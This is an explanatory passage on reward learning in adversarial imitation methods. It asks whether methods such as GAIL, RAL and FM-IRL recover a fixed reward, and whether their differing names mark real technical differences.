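Bou and colleagues write that judges can "infer hard-to-specify reward functions from example answers", but RAL's reward keeps changing as its judge learns. In the grant-proposal experiment, they kept two copies of the judge. One trained on new answers, while the other was gradually updated to match it and supplied the reward. Getting a fixed reward function would mean choosing which copy to save and when.

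### Is the dispute only about words?

Two papers with mostly the same authors give the best evidence that researchers do not always draw the line by whether a method recovers a reward. *FM-IRL* (2025) calls its approach inverse reinforcement learning. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) uses the same log-odds reward and nearly the same discriminator, but calls its approach on-policy distillation, meaning that a student model learns from a teacher's feedback on the student's own behaviour. Both papers say that the reward is grounded in adversarial imitation. Each justifies its new name by pointing to an extra term that pulls the student towards expert-like actions, but that term does not affect whether the method recovers a reward.

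The later version adds a temperature to the discriminator and supplies target actions for states the student visits. Neither change alters the kind of reward the method learns. Many of the disagreements among researchers would disappear if they dropped the names and described what each method computes and keeps.

But part of the disagreement over GAIL is about whether a discriminator from a real training run contains enough information to train a good new policy. This is an empirical question, and Villin and colleagues' single test does not settle it. A fuller answer would require saving the discriminator at several stages of training and using each copy to train new policies in both the original and changed environments.
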